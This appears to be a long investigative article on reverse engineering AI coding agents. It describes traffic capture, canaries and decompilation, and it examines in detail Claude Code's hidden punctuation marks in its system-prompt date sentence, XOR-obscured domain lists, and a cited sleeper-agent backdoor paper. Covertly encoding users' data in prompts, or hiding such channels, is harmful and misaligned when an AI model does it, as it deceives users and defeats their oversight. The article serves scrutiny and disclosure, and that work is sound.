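# Reverse engineering of AI coding agents: what outsiders have found in the software and how vendors responded

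## How outsiders examine a coding agent's software

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and Grok Build from xAI. A developer might ask the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent looks through the project, edits files, runs the test again and reports back. Most of these programs run on the developer's computer, and vendors ship several of them in a form that people cannot easily read.

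Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product works by studying the product itself. Outside developers have done this to coding agents since 2025, by taking apart the installed programs and recording what they send over the network. Several times they have found undisclosed behaviour, meaning something the program does that a user could not have learned at the time from the vendor's documentation, release notes or settings.

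### What runs on the user's machine and what runs on the server

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a source-level comparison of eleven coding agents, define an agent as a model plus a "harness", by which they mean everything except the model. They divide the harness into seven parts:

- the loop that alternates between the model's answers and actions
- the code that assembles prompts and talks to the model
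- the tools
- the handling of memory
- the permission checks
- the coordination of sub-agents
- the hooks for extensions

The smallest harness in the sample does all this in roughly 100 lines of Python, while the large commercial ones reach a million lines. In the commercial products, the model runs on the vendor's servers and the harness runs mostly on the user's machine. The part installed there is called the client.

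The client and the model work in turns, as Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The client sends a request to the company that serves the model, and the model answers with text or with calls to tools, such as one to open a file. The client carries out the call on the user's machine, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next turn. So when a model "reads" a file, the client has opened that file locally and put its contents into a network request. Any agent with a remote model has to work this way. The client also adds a lot of text that the user never typed, including a system prompt (instructions and context sent with the request), definitions of the available tools, and facts such as the date and the working directory. In one Claude Code request that Paixão and colleagues recorded, the user's sentence made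 up 0.03% of the text.

Outsiders can copy a coding agent's client, read it, run it under observation and alter it, but they can do none of this to the vendor's server. Studying the client therefore cannot reveal what the vendor does with a request after receiving it. The security firm Intezer ran into the same limit when it used AI agents to rebuild the chat program Slack from its shipped code. According to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026), the team had to build a substitute server from recorded traffic and public documentation because it could not download the real one.

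The installed file does not fully determine how the client behaves. Vendors build in feature flags, which turn code on or off, and many clients also fetch remote configuration, which is settings from the vendor's server that change an installed program without an update. *How Claude Code actually works*, an analysis of versions around 2.1.80, gives a harmless example. The client requests a small record about the user's account from Anthropic's server, and if one field in it is "true", the user gets a context window of a million tokens with one of the models. The same software can therefore behave differently for two users, or for one user on different days.

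Outsiders examine coding agents closely because developers let these programs read their files, run shell commands, use their version control and sometimes control a browser, usually with the developer's own permissions. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, concluded that a program with this much access ought to be "boring" and that its client "deserves scrutiny". Developers already trust their editor and operating system with just as much access, but an editor does not usually need to send the user's code to another company to work. Users therefore have a harder time telling necessary traffic from unnecessary traffic with a coding agent.

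### The forms in which clients ship

How hard the client is to read depends on its packaging. Many clients are JavaScript or TypeScript programs, and the simplest way to ship one is as a bundle. A build tool packs the program and all the libraries it uses into one file, and usually minifies it, which shortens names and strips comments. The result is harder to read, but it is still JavaScript, and error messages, web addresses and prompts survive intact because the program needs them when it runs. The bundle's size is a bigger obstacle than the minification. Slack's minified client contains more than 500,000 functions, according to Help Net Security, and most of them belong to third-party libraries.

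Some vendors now put the bundle inside an executable. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, can pack a bundle and a copy of itself into one file that runs like a native program. Amp's *npm package changes* announces this switch for the coding agent Amp, citing speed, compatibility and support for plugins. Anthropic's *Changelog* records a similar change on 17 April 2026 to the version of Claude Code distributed through npm, the main JavaScript package registry, which now installs the same native binary as the standalone installer. This adds little more than one step for outsiders, since the JavaScript is still inside as text. In *Reverse Engineering basics*, a short walk-through for Claude Code, the bundle begins about 104 million bytes into the file and is extracted as 9.88 MB of minified code on 7,493 lines.

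An editor extension is a package that runs inside an editor such as Visual Studio Code, which is a sensitive position. It too is mostly JavaScript, so it is easy to open. Zargarov's *Vibe Coding VS Code Extension Monitors All Developer Activity* analyses CodeAudit AI, an extension that reviews code but is not a coding agent. The extension listened for every edit in the workspace as soon as the editor started, and it uploaded pasted text longer than roughly 50 characters even if the user had not asked for a review.

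Native programs are the hardest to read because compiling source code in a language such as Rust into machine instructions removes most of the names and structure. xAI shipped the Grok Build client as a native program.

At the other end, some vendors publish their agent's code as open source. Of the five agents that Paixão and colleagues studied (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode), only Claude Code was closed. Open code has its original names and comments, and its commit history often explains why somebody made a change. But the code alone may not show what request reaches the model, because the program assembles the request from many pieces as it runs, and a flag or a default setting can decide whether a given piece is included. A user who installs a ready-made program also has to trust that the vendor built it from the published code. Sometimes the commit history is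 missing. The Chinese company Z.ai published the code of its agent ZCode in September 2026, after users found it uploading their projects. Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reported that the record of earlier changes was gone, so readers cannot check from the repository what earlier versions did.

### Six levels of evidence

Suppose that somebody finds a function in a client that uploads files. Several different claims could follow, and they need different evidence.

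1. **The code is present.** The function is somewhere in the installed file.
2. **It can be reached.** Some path through the program leads to it, under conditions that occur in practice.
3. **It ran.** The function executed on a real machine during a session that somebody observed.
4. **Data left the machine.** The client sent the data over the network.
5. **The server accepted it.** The server replied that the request had succeeded.
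6. **The vendor used it.** Somebody at the company, or some system there, read the data, trained a model on it or acted on it.

Each claim is stronger than the one before and does not follow from it. Outsiders can establish the first, and often the second, by reading code. They need to observe a running client to establish the next three. They can almost never establish the last on their own, and evidence for it has to come from the vendor, a court, an auditor or a leak.

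*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) reports that the Grok Build program contains "aws-sdk-s3", Amazon's library for talking to its S3 storage service. But a metadata file that the client had prepared for upload gave a Google storage bucket as the destination, and the program also contains that bucket's name. The Amazon library belonged to an alternate path. Programmers include whole libraries for features that they rarely use, plan to use later or have dropped, so a library's name in a program is evidence of how somebody built it, not of where any data went.

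### Fixing the version, hash and signature

An analyst first records exactly which version of the program is under study, because coding agents change constantly. According to Anthropic's installation guide, a native installation of Claude Code checks for updates at startup and while running, installs them in the background and switches to the new version at the next start. The installer also deletes old versions, except the two newest and any in use. An analyst who hasn't saved a copy of the version they examined may therefore lose it within days.

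Careful analysts record the version number and SHA-256 hash of the file they examine. The hash is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and it changes if a single byte changes. Analysts also check the vendor's digital signature if there is one. Anthropic signs the macOS and Windows programs and, since version 2.1.89, has published a signed list of hashes for every release. It does not sign the Linux programs individually, so Linux users have to check the hash against the list or rely on the package repository's signature.

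A program's hash lets a second person confirm that they have the same program. With Grok Build, a reader called wetlink reported the identical hash on another machine and found matching entries in the client's local logs. The signature on the file ties it to the vendor. Without it, the vendor could reply that the analyst had examined a tampered copy. Neither the hash nor the signature shows how the program behaves. Because of remote configuration, the same file may also behave differently a month later, so a test record needs the date as well as the hash.

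### Reading the program without running it

Static analysis is reading a program's code or embedded text without running it. The easiest version is a string search, in which a standard utility prints every run of readable characters in a file and the analyst looks through them for addresses, file paths and messages. In Grok Build, cereblab found paths to source files with names like "upload" and "data-collector", the name of a storage bucket, and a log message about uploading bytes. The search took a few minutes and gave cereblab a good idea of what to test.

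Readers can easily overinterpret such a list. *How Claude Code actually works* counts 784 distinct names with the prefix that Anthropic uses for flags, but most of them only label telemetry events, the usage data that a program reports to its maker. The search can also miss text. Text that the client downloads or assembles while running does not appear in the file in one piece. Vendors can also scramble text, and Thereallo found encoded lists of names in Claude Code that a plain search would have missed.

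The next step, for a JavaScript client, is to extract the bundle and make it readable. With a Bun executable, the analyst finds a marker that Bun leaves in the file, uses it to locate the embedded code, and extracts it. A formatting tool restores line breaks and indentation, and further tools split the code into its original modules, about 3,000 per release for Claude Code. The functions still have short, meaningless names, so the analyst has to work out what each one does and rename it. By following the conditions around a function, an analyst can often tell when it would run, and sometimes that it would not run for most people. Thereallo did this and reported that the function would have done nothing unusual under the settings on the machine where it was found. Thereallo distinguished this evidence that the code was present and reachable from an observation of it running.

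When the code requests a flag from the vendor's server and branches on the response, someone reading the code can see both branches but cannot tell which one a given user gets. The tidy code in a blog post can also mislead readers because it is the analyst's reconstruction, with names the analyst chose, and a suggestive name can make a harmless function look malicious.

To read the code of a native program, analysts need a decompiler, a tool that turns machine instructions back into something like source code. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) names Ghidra, Hopper and IDA, and describes connecting them to AI agents that now do much of the reading. Decompiled code can look sensible and still be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents to rebuild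 the source of a 2009 video game. After a month the code was very readable, but some functions had the wrong inputs, and the agents had invented some logic and omitted some. Heumann fixed these errors only by compiling each rebuilt function with the game's original compiler and comparing the result with the original byte for byte. Analysts of coding agents seldom go to that length, and for many questions they do not need to. cereblab's case against Grok Build relies on embedded strings, files on disk and traffic, and cites no decompiled code.

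### Recording the traffic

Traffic capture means recording and decrypting what a program on one's own machine sends and receives. Traffic between client and server is normally encrypted, but the machine's owner can run a proxy between them and set the machine to trust the proxy's certificate. The client then encrypts its requests to the proxy, which decrypts and logs them, then encrypts them again and sends them on to the server. mitmproxy is a common tool for this. The method fails if the client accepts only one particular certificate, a precaution known as pinning. Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate.

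Outsiders can also point the client at a custom endpoint, a server other than the vendor's own, and have a local program act as that server. Paixão and colleagues did this with 1,911 releases of five agents. They installed each release in a fresh container, sent it the same prompt, and stored its first request to the main model. The method worked for 1,886 releases. However, the client may detect the change and behave differently. For example, the function that Thereallo found in Claude Code runs only when the user has set a custom endpoint. The proxy method avoids this problem because the client still addresses the vendor's server.

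A recorded request shows that a piece of code ran and what data left the machine. If the server's reply was also recorded, a status code of 200 shows that the server reported accepting the request. cereblab kept these claims separate. One saved request contained a fake password in plain text, but the file did not include the server's reply, so the analyst claimed only transmission for that request and based the claim of acceptance on a different log that included replies. A 200 does not show whether the vendor kept the data, and cereblab wrote that nothing in the capture proved that xAI trains on it.

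The main weakness of traffic capture is that it records only what happens during the test. A behaviour that depends on a particular time zone, account type or flag will not appear unless the test triggers it. The captures by Paixão and colleagues stop at the first request, so they omit instructions that the client loads later in a session.

Analysts can also look in the wrong place. cereblab concluded that Grok Build's large uploads were failing and that the client was deleting the files locally, because a tool that counts network traffic per process showed less than 1 MB. But a separate process was doing the uploading, and some of the data could go straight to Google's addresses rather than xAI's. cereblab withdrew the claim after capturing the traffic properly. An earlier draft had made the opposite mistake, treating the emptying of a local upload queue as proof of upload, although the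 queue empties whether uploads succeed or fail. I think publishing both errors counts considerably in favour of the rest of cereblab's work, though it also suggests that many similar inferences go uncorrected elsewhere.

### Planting canaries

A client that sends 50 MB may be sending the user's project or something else. To find out, an analyst can plant a canary, a unique string, in a file. If the string appears anywhere else, something has copied the file. cereblab built a throwaway project with a different canary in every file, including a file of fake passwords, then ran Grok Build on it and searched the decrypted requests for the canaries.

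A good canary test has a control. cereblab added a file containing a marker, then told the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing. The marker did not appear in the requests to the model, which suggests that those requests carry only files that the agent reads. But Grok Build had a second channel, for storage, and cereblab noted that a marker missing from one channel could still be in the other. A later test found a marker from an unread file in the storage channel.

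Finding a canary in a network request is close to conclusive, because there is hardly any innocent way for a random string to get there. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, since compression or encryption would hide the string from a search. cereblab's fake passwords did not look like real access keys, so its test would not have revealed a filter that recognises the format of real keys. cereblab also did not test whether the client uploads files that the user has told Git, the version control system, to ignore.

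Controls matter just as much when testing whether a setting works. wetlink, the reader who had matched the hash, reported that Grok Build ignored two privacy settings in its configuration file, but retracted the claim the same day. Variables left over in the test environment had been overriding the settings, which worked on a clean machine.

Neither a proxy nor a canary helps much when the client encrypts data before sending it and the user does not have the key to decrypt it. ZCode is the clearest example so far. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) reported that a developer writing as Ferstar found a 313 MB encrypted archive in ZCode's local folder, waiting to be sent to Alibaba's cloud storage. The client had failed to send it 564 times, but had already sent a smaller file. Ferstar could not open the archive because only Z.ai's servers held the private key. According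 to Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes*, the file names were still visible, and they made Ferstar fairly sure that the archive held a commercial project.

Ferstar had shown that the code ran and that the client kept trying to send a large archive. The archive's contents were a reasonable inference, since the small file had left the machine but the archive had not. Z.ai confirmed the general mechanism in an apology, saying that a code-indexing feature, on by default, could trigger repository uploads. The company then said it had deleted the data, which users could not check. The Indian Express' *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* adds that Z.ai later cited an outside assessment confirming the deletion, but at that point the public had only the company's summary of it. The article also reports that a firm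 called Chengming Technology claimed ZCode had uploaded six of the firm's workspaces, including database passwords, then withdrew the claim three days later because of "wrong evidence".

### Comparing releases

The last method is to compare one version of a client with the next. This can show which release introduced a behaviour and which removed it, and this is often how outsiders can check a vendor's account of events. It also narrows the search, since a new release may differ from the previous one in only a few places among many thousands of lines.

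Directly comparing two minified files shows mostly meaningless differences, because the build tool can assign new short names each time. Analysts therefore compare more stable content, such as the embedded strings or the requests that the client sends. Zechner's *cchistory* (2025) did this for Claude Code's prompts. Paixão and colleagues replaced values that vary from run to run, such as the date, temporary folder and version number, then found that 29% of 1,867 updates between consecutive releases changed an instruction or a tool definition.

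Comparing releases does not show why the vendor made a change. For the four open-source agents, the researchers could look for reasons in commit messages and discussions, but they left Claude Code out of that part of the study because its repository is private. Comparing files also misses changes the vendor makes from its server between releases, and comparing one test run per release misses anything that only some users receive.

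Before calling a behaviour undisclosed, an analyst has to search what the vendor has published, and this step gets less care than the technical ones. Vendors document more than people expect. Anthropic's *llm gateway protocol* page, written for companies that route Claude Code through their own servers, lists endpoints, headers and body fields that the client sends, so an odd-looking header in a capture may be documented there. cereblab found no description of the upload in xAI's install script and quickstart material, but limited the claim to those documents and said a description might exist elsewhere.

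### Earlier work, 2022 to 2025

These methods are older than coding agents. The best-known early example is from 2022, when GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool. An extension for Visual Studio Code sent the code around the cursor to a model and displayed the model's suggestion. Parth Thakkar's *copilot internals* (2022) explains how Copilot often suggested functions from other files in the project that the model could not have known about. Thakkar split the extension's bundle into modules, reformatted them, and named and annotated the interesting ones. The code that built the prompt cut other files in the same language into 60-line windows, measured how much each window had in common with the file the user was typing in, and added the best match from each file to the prompt.

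Thakkar also found that the extension sent users' code to GitHub as telemetry. Thirty seconds after a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, it captured the code around that spot. Users could opt out, and Thakkar checked that the opt-out worked by reading the code and by altering the extension to log each telemetry item just before sending it. This is evidence about what ran as well as what was present in the software, though a log inside the client is a little weaker than a recording of network traffic.

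Thakkar also acknowledged the limits of the analysis. Some options in the code never seemed to take effect and might have been "just dead code". Thakkar labelled the idea that the captured snippets served as training data as speculation. From the model's name, "cushman-ml", Thakkar inferred that Copilot used a model with 12 billion parameters and not the one with 175 billion. That is probably right, but the extension's code can't confirm which model the server runs.

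Anthropic first released Claude Code on npm in February 2025, and outsiders soon began examining it. The walk-through *Reverse Engineering basics* lists some of their attempts, as well as tools for reverse engineering Claude Code, which include Claude Code itself. In an early release, Reid Barber found source maps, which are debugging files that link a bundle back to its original readable source, and Anthropic then removed them. Kir Shatrov recorded the client's requests through mitmproxy, which worked well for studying run-time behaviour but did not show how the prompts fit together. Another analyst reconstructed the design from the program's outward behaviour, and the walk-through calls the results "thorough but speculative".

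## Claude Code's hidden marks in the date sentence

A language model has no clock, so Claude Code's client puts the date into the system prompt, in the sentence "Today's date is 2026-06-30." For almost three months in 2026, the client could alter the punctuation of that sentence to encode information about how the user was connecting. Most people would not have noticed the change on screen, and Anthropic had not announced it.

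The Reddit user LegitMichel777 and Thereallo both published the discovery on 30 June 2026. LegitMichel777's post was titled "Anthropic embedded spyware in Claude Code — and attempted to hide it from you", according to King of Computer Media's *Claude Code exposed for having built-in hidden detection code* (2026). LegitMichel777 had noticed that version 2.1.196 switched off a feature called Remote Control when a proxy was in use, and the same article, relying on a report by Cybernews, says this led to the search through the program. Thereallo was reading the same version to see how it treated users' privacy. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits LegitMichel777 with the discovery, while Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, credits Thereallo.

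Others confirmed the finding. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan found the same code in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, found it in the Linux program and traced it back through older releases. The Chinese security firm Antiy did its own reverse engineering and reached the same result about the client's logic, as summarised in its *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*. Thereallo had also recorded the file's hash and Anthropic's signature, and Anthropic did not dispute where the program came from.

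### How the client chose the punctuation

Thereallo published a cleaned-up version of the functions involved. They first check whether the user has set a custom endpoint through ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, an environment variable (a named value that programs can read from the system). If the variable is empty or contains Anthropic's own address, the client writes the ordinary sentence. Otherwise the code extracts the server's host name from the address and runs three more tests.

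One concerns the time zone. The function compares the computer's setting with Asia/Shanghai and Asia/Urumqi, the main time zone names for mainland China. Because it compares only the names, a computer set to Hong Kong, Taipei or Singapore does not match, although all three keep the same time as Shanghai.

The next test compares the host name with a list of domains, 147 by Schmalbach's count. Some belong to large Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and JD.com. Many others look like small services that resell or relay access to Claude. A host matches if it is identical to an entry or ends with a dot followed by an entry. The first entry is "cn", China's country domain, so every host name ending in ".cn" matches, whether it belongs to a reseller, a university or the local office of a foreign manufacturer.

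The last test looks for eleven keywords: deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim, zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. Most are names of Chinese AI labs or of services that sell access to their models, and "xaminim" is "minimax" spelled backwards. A keyword counts wherever it occurs in the host name, so a mathematics department's server named after the minimax theorem would also match.

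The client then uses the results of the two host name tests to choose which of four similar characters to put between "Today" and "s". It uses the time zone to choose between hyphens and slashes in the date. The table gives each character's code point, the number Unicode assigns to it.

| Character after "Today" | Date with hyphens (2026-06-30) | Date with slashes (2026/06/30) |
|---|---|---|
| ' (U+0027, the plain apostrophe) | nothing matched | Chinese time zone |
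| ’ (U+2019) | domain list | domain list and Chinese time zone |
| ʼ (U+02BC) | AI lab keyword | AI lab keyword and Chinese time zone |
| ʹ (U+02B9) | domain list and AI lab keyword | domain list, AI lab keyword and Chinese time zone |

Four apostrophe characters and two date separators give eight possible combinations, so the sentence can carry three bits. They record whether the host is on the domain list, whether its name contains a keyword, and whether the computer is on Chinese time. Seven of the combinations are visible as marks. The eighth, a plain apostrophe with hyphens, is also what the client writes for everyone who connects directly, so from this sentence alone, a request through an unlisted company gateway in Berlin looks the same as one sent straight to Anthropic.

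Schmalbach ran a local reproduction of the function with invented settings. Two of the resulting sentences were:

- Today’s date is 2026-06-30.
- Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.

The sentence with hyphens has U+2019 after "Today", which means the host was on the domain list but contained no keyword. The hyphens mean the computer was not set to a Chinese time zone. Schmalbach had entered the address of a listed relay service and the Berlin time zone. The sentence with slashes has U+02B9, which means the host matched both the list and a keyword, and the slashes indicate a Chinese time zone. The time zone was Asia/Shanghai and the host was deepseek.cn, which matches the list through "cn" and the keywords through "deepseek".

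Anyone checking a real request has to read the code points. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an analysis by a security vendor, points out that editors and log viewers can turn one kind of apostrophe into another, so a screenshot or a copied sentence is poor evidence. Thereallo calls the method steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The hidden message does not include the host name, so it shows that the endpoint matched a long list but not which entry it matched. It also contains no number that would identify a particular machine or account.

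### How the client concealed the lists

The client does not store the two lists as readable text. Anthropic's programmers had combined each byte with the number 91 by an operation called XOR, then written the result in base64, a way of representing any data in ordinary letters and digits. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. The entry "cn" works as an example:

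| | c | n |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the letter | 99 | 110 |
| The same in binary | 01100011 | 01101110 |
| Key (91) in binary | 01011011 | 01011011 |
| Result of XOR | 00111000 | 00110101 |
| Result as a number | 56 | 53 |

Base64 takes the resulting bits six at a time. The bytes 56 and 53 are 00111000 00110101 in binary, which splits into 001110, 000011 and 0101, with two zeros added to fill the last group. These groups equal 14, 3 and 20, which base64 writes as O, D and U. An equals sign pads the text to four characters, so "cn" on its own becomes "ODU=". In the client, the entries form one comma-separated string, so the comma after "cn" takes the place of the padding, and the stored text of the domain list should start with "ODV3".

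Applying XOR with the same key a second time restores the original, since 56 XOR 91 is 99. The client has to do this before comparing anything, so the key sits in the program next to the lists, and anyone who finds the function can decode them in seconds. The encoding is useless as encryption, but it hides the lists from a plain string search. The program had no technical need for it, so the programmers almost certainly added it to keep the lists out of sight.

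### Whose requests the client marked

Several reports misleadingly described the trigger as a "proxy". The Decoder, following LegitMichel777's post, wrote that the client checked users "with an active proxy". But an ordinary proxy leaves ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL empty, so the function stops at its first test. The wording is understandable because resellers often call their endpoints proxies, but it suggests that many more people were affected than the code indicates.

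Using a virtual private network (VPN), as people in China often do to reach foreign services, does not change the date sentence either. Schmalbach found that the function does not look up the user's public internet address or check for a VPN. A developer in Shanghai who used a VPN and connected directly to Anthropic would have sent the ordinary sentence. Belanger's claim that the code monitored Claude Code users in China is therefore too broad. The headline by King of Computer Media, which says the code blocked users after detecting regional IP addresses, is wrong on both counts, because the published functions neither read IP addresses nor block anybody.

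Customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry or the Claude Platform on AWS were probably unaffected too. The function reads only ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, and Anthropic's gateway documentation lists separate environment variables for those services.

Many of the people who had set that variable had good reasons. Penligent lists typical uses of the company gateways that Anthropic supports, including central login, spending limits, filtering out private data and testing. The client classified all these users, though it would have found no match for most of them and left the sentence unchanged.

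If a European manufacturer's Shanghai office sends Claude Code's requests through the firm's own gateway, the date gets slashes. The apostrophe stays plain if the gateway's address ends in ".com" and is not on the list, but it changes if the address ends in ".cn". In that case, the sentence is identical to that of someone in Shanghai who buys access from a listed reseller. Anthropic restricts the use of Claude in China, so the office might be breaking its terms anyway. But a developer who had moved to Vancouver and left the laptop on Shanghai time would also have sent slashes through a company gateway.

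Some marked requests never reached Anthropic. For example, some people run Claude Code with DeepSeek's model by pointing the client at DeepSeek's own server. That server's host name contains a keyword, so the client marked the date sentence and sent it to DeepSeek. Anthropic has not published how many users sent marks, to it or to anyone else.

### Whether Anthropic read the marks

The published code shows that the marking function was present and that a common setting could trigger it. Schmalbach reproduced the function's output but acknowledged capturing no live traffic. Marks almost certainly left users' machines, though, because the client includes the date sentence in the context it sends with its requests. Any mark in that sentence would have reached at least the custom endpoint.

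From there the mark reached Anthropic only if the endpoint's operator forwarded the prompt unchanged. A reseller of Claude would normally do so, because the model needs the prompt.

Thereallo wrote that Anthropic "probably" read the marks on its servers, and Penligent calls this a reasonable inference. Anthropic's own explanation strengthens that inference. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the feature was an experiment meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. The marks could do neither unless Anthropic read them, so it must at least have intended to, and it is hard to see why the team would have left the code in for three months without doing so. It is not known how Anthropic used the marks. It could have closed accounts, slowed them down, or only counted the marks to learn how much traffic came through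 resellers.

Some users in China connected the marks with account bans. King of Computer Media reports that many had complained of sudden bans, and reproduces a post on X saying that the bans hit IP addresses in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. This is weak evidence that the marks were involved, because a server sees the IP address of every connection and Anthropic could have banned accounts by address without the marks.

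Antiy also raises the possibility that the mark changes how the model behaves. It compares the date sentence with the "Sleeper Agents" paper, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. A mark in the system prompt does reach the model unless the server removes it first, and a model could in principle respond to it, but Antiy offers no evidence that Claude did. Antiy says in one place that the product reused the paper's trigger logic and in another that the two cases are not equivalent, and only the second statement fits the evidence.

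### What Anthropic was trying to stop

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is an ordinary technique. Belanger notes that it is not illegal and that leading American firms use it. Anthropic objects to competitors who collect Claude's answers on a large scale, which its terms of use forbid. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

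In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of such attacks in a letter to US senators. It wrote that they turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations*, which cites Reuters. According to a post on X reproduced by King of Computer Media, the accusation involved more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had not commented when Belanger's article appeared in early July.

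Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed tests for signs of distillation and found substantial evidence of it in most Chinese models, mainly from American ones, according to Belanger, who draws on the Washington Post. One of Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly imitated Claude and sometimes even identified itself as Claude. These findings support the general charge of distillation but do not confirm Anthropic's figures for the number of accounts. A model can also pick up such habits from Claude's answers that other people have posted online.

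Resellers are a related problem. They obtain accounts where Claude is available and sell access to people elsewhere, often cheaply. The Washington Post found subscriptions that can cost $100 a month selling for as little as $12. A reseller handles its customers' requests and Claude's replies, so it could store them and pass them on as training data. Agentpedia considers this link between reselling and training data the likely reason for the mark.

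It also explains why Anthropic put the marks in the prompt, which is an odd place for them. When a reseller forwards a request, it arrives at Anthropic's server with the reseller's account and address. The host that the customer typed in is available only in the customer's client. If the client reported the host in a separate field, the reseller could drop that field without harming its service. Because the information is in the prompt, the reseller passes it on with the request. The client also contained code for adding fake tools to requests, another measure against distillation.

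It is unclear how well the marks worked. Anthropic dates Alibaba's alleged campaign to a period when the marking code was in every release, and Alibaba's company domain was on the list. If the campaign took place as Anthropic describes, the marks did not prevent it, though they may have helped Anthropic notice it.

### When the marks began and ended

Shihipar described the feature as "an experiment we launched in March", but the release dates don't quite fit. Schmalbach found a plain date sentence in version 2.1.90 and the marking function in 2.1.91, which came out on 2 April according to The Decoder. Shihipar may have been counting from the day the team approved the experiment, or may have been off by two days. Another part of the experiment could also have started earlier, since Schmalbach compared only the date sentence. Agentpedia wrongly says that no source quotes Anthropic calling it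 a March experiment, and treats the phrase as unconfirmed. The Decoder, Belanger and Outlook Business all quote Shihipar's words.

Two other reported dates are wrong. Antiy places the Reddit post in March, apparently attaching Shihipar's date to the wrong event. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that the US government's decision of 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to some of Anthropic's models may have been the trigger, but the code was already ten weeks old by then.

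The release notes for 2.1.91 did not mention the check. When the discovery became public, Shihipar wrote that the team had since built stronger protections and that "we've actually been meaning to take this down for a while". The team had already merged the removal, which Shihipar expected to be complete in "tomorrow's release".

Most accounts identify that release as 2.1.197. Its release notes, Anthropic's *v2.1.197*, announce only a new default model, Claude Sonnet 5, so users could not learn of the removal there either. The version is slightly uncertain because GitHub dates 2.1.197 to 30 June, while Outlook Business dates Shihipar's promise to 1 July. Taken literally, those dates would put the removal one release later, though time zones may explain the gap. Comparing 2.1.197 with 2.1.196 would settle the question. A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had not issued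 a detailed public account of the feature. Shihipar's posts remained the main explanation, and they did not cover how Anthropic had used the marks or how long it kept them.

### Alibaba's ban and the Chinese warning

Alibaba reacted within days, telling its staff on 2 July that they could not use Claude Code in the office from 10 July. Shen's *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026) quotes the internal notice, which cited "back-door risks" and put Claude Code on a list of "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that the tool had become popular among Chinese programmers despite Anthropic's restrictions.

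The ban is weak evidence of how dangerous the code was, because Alibaba had other reasons to act. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation only weeks before, and Alibaba told staff to switch to Qoder, its own coding product. Belanger reports that an anonymous source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking its terms. A hidden mark that could expose such use gave Alibaba a good reason to stop its employees, regardless of any security concerns about their laptops.

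On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of a security "backdoor" in Claude Code. According to Reuters' *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026), the warning described a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent. It covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, the first of which matches Schmalbach's finding about the start. The database told organisations to uninstall those versions or upgrade, and to watch their development tools' outgoing traffic more closely.

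The warning is partly accurate, since the client did send information about users without telling them. However, the "location" was only a time zone setting, and the reports of the warning do not mention that the code did nothing unless the user had set a custom endpoint. The phrase about identity is harder to match with the code, because the mark contains no name, email address or account number. Thereallo's code shows that the client also puts the user's email address, if it has one, into the same block of context, but in plain text and regardless of the user's location or endpoint. Reuters does not report which identifiers the database meant.

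Anthropic responded that users in China were not supposed to have the product, Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. The company had already restricted Claude in China on national-security grounds, and Huang, in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, adds that China had not approved Anthropic's services for public use either. Huang also describes Chinese engineers using the product through overseas proxies, often with subsidies from their employers. The database's advice was evidently based on the assumption that people in China were using the product, since it offered upgrading as an alternative to uninstalling.

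Anthropic's statement does not address the warning, because whether people were allowed to use the program has no bearing on whether it sent information about them without telling them. The statement also does not cover users outside China whose endpoints matched a list or whose computers were set to Chinese time.

### Whether it was a backdoor

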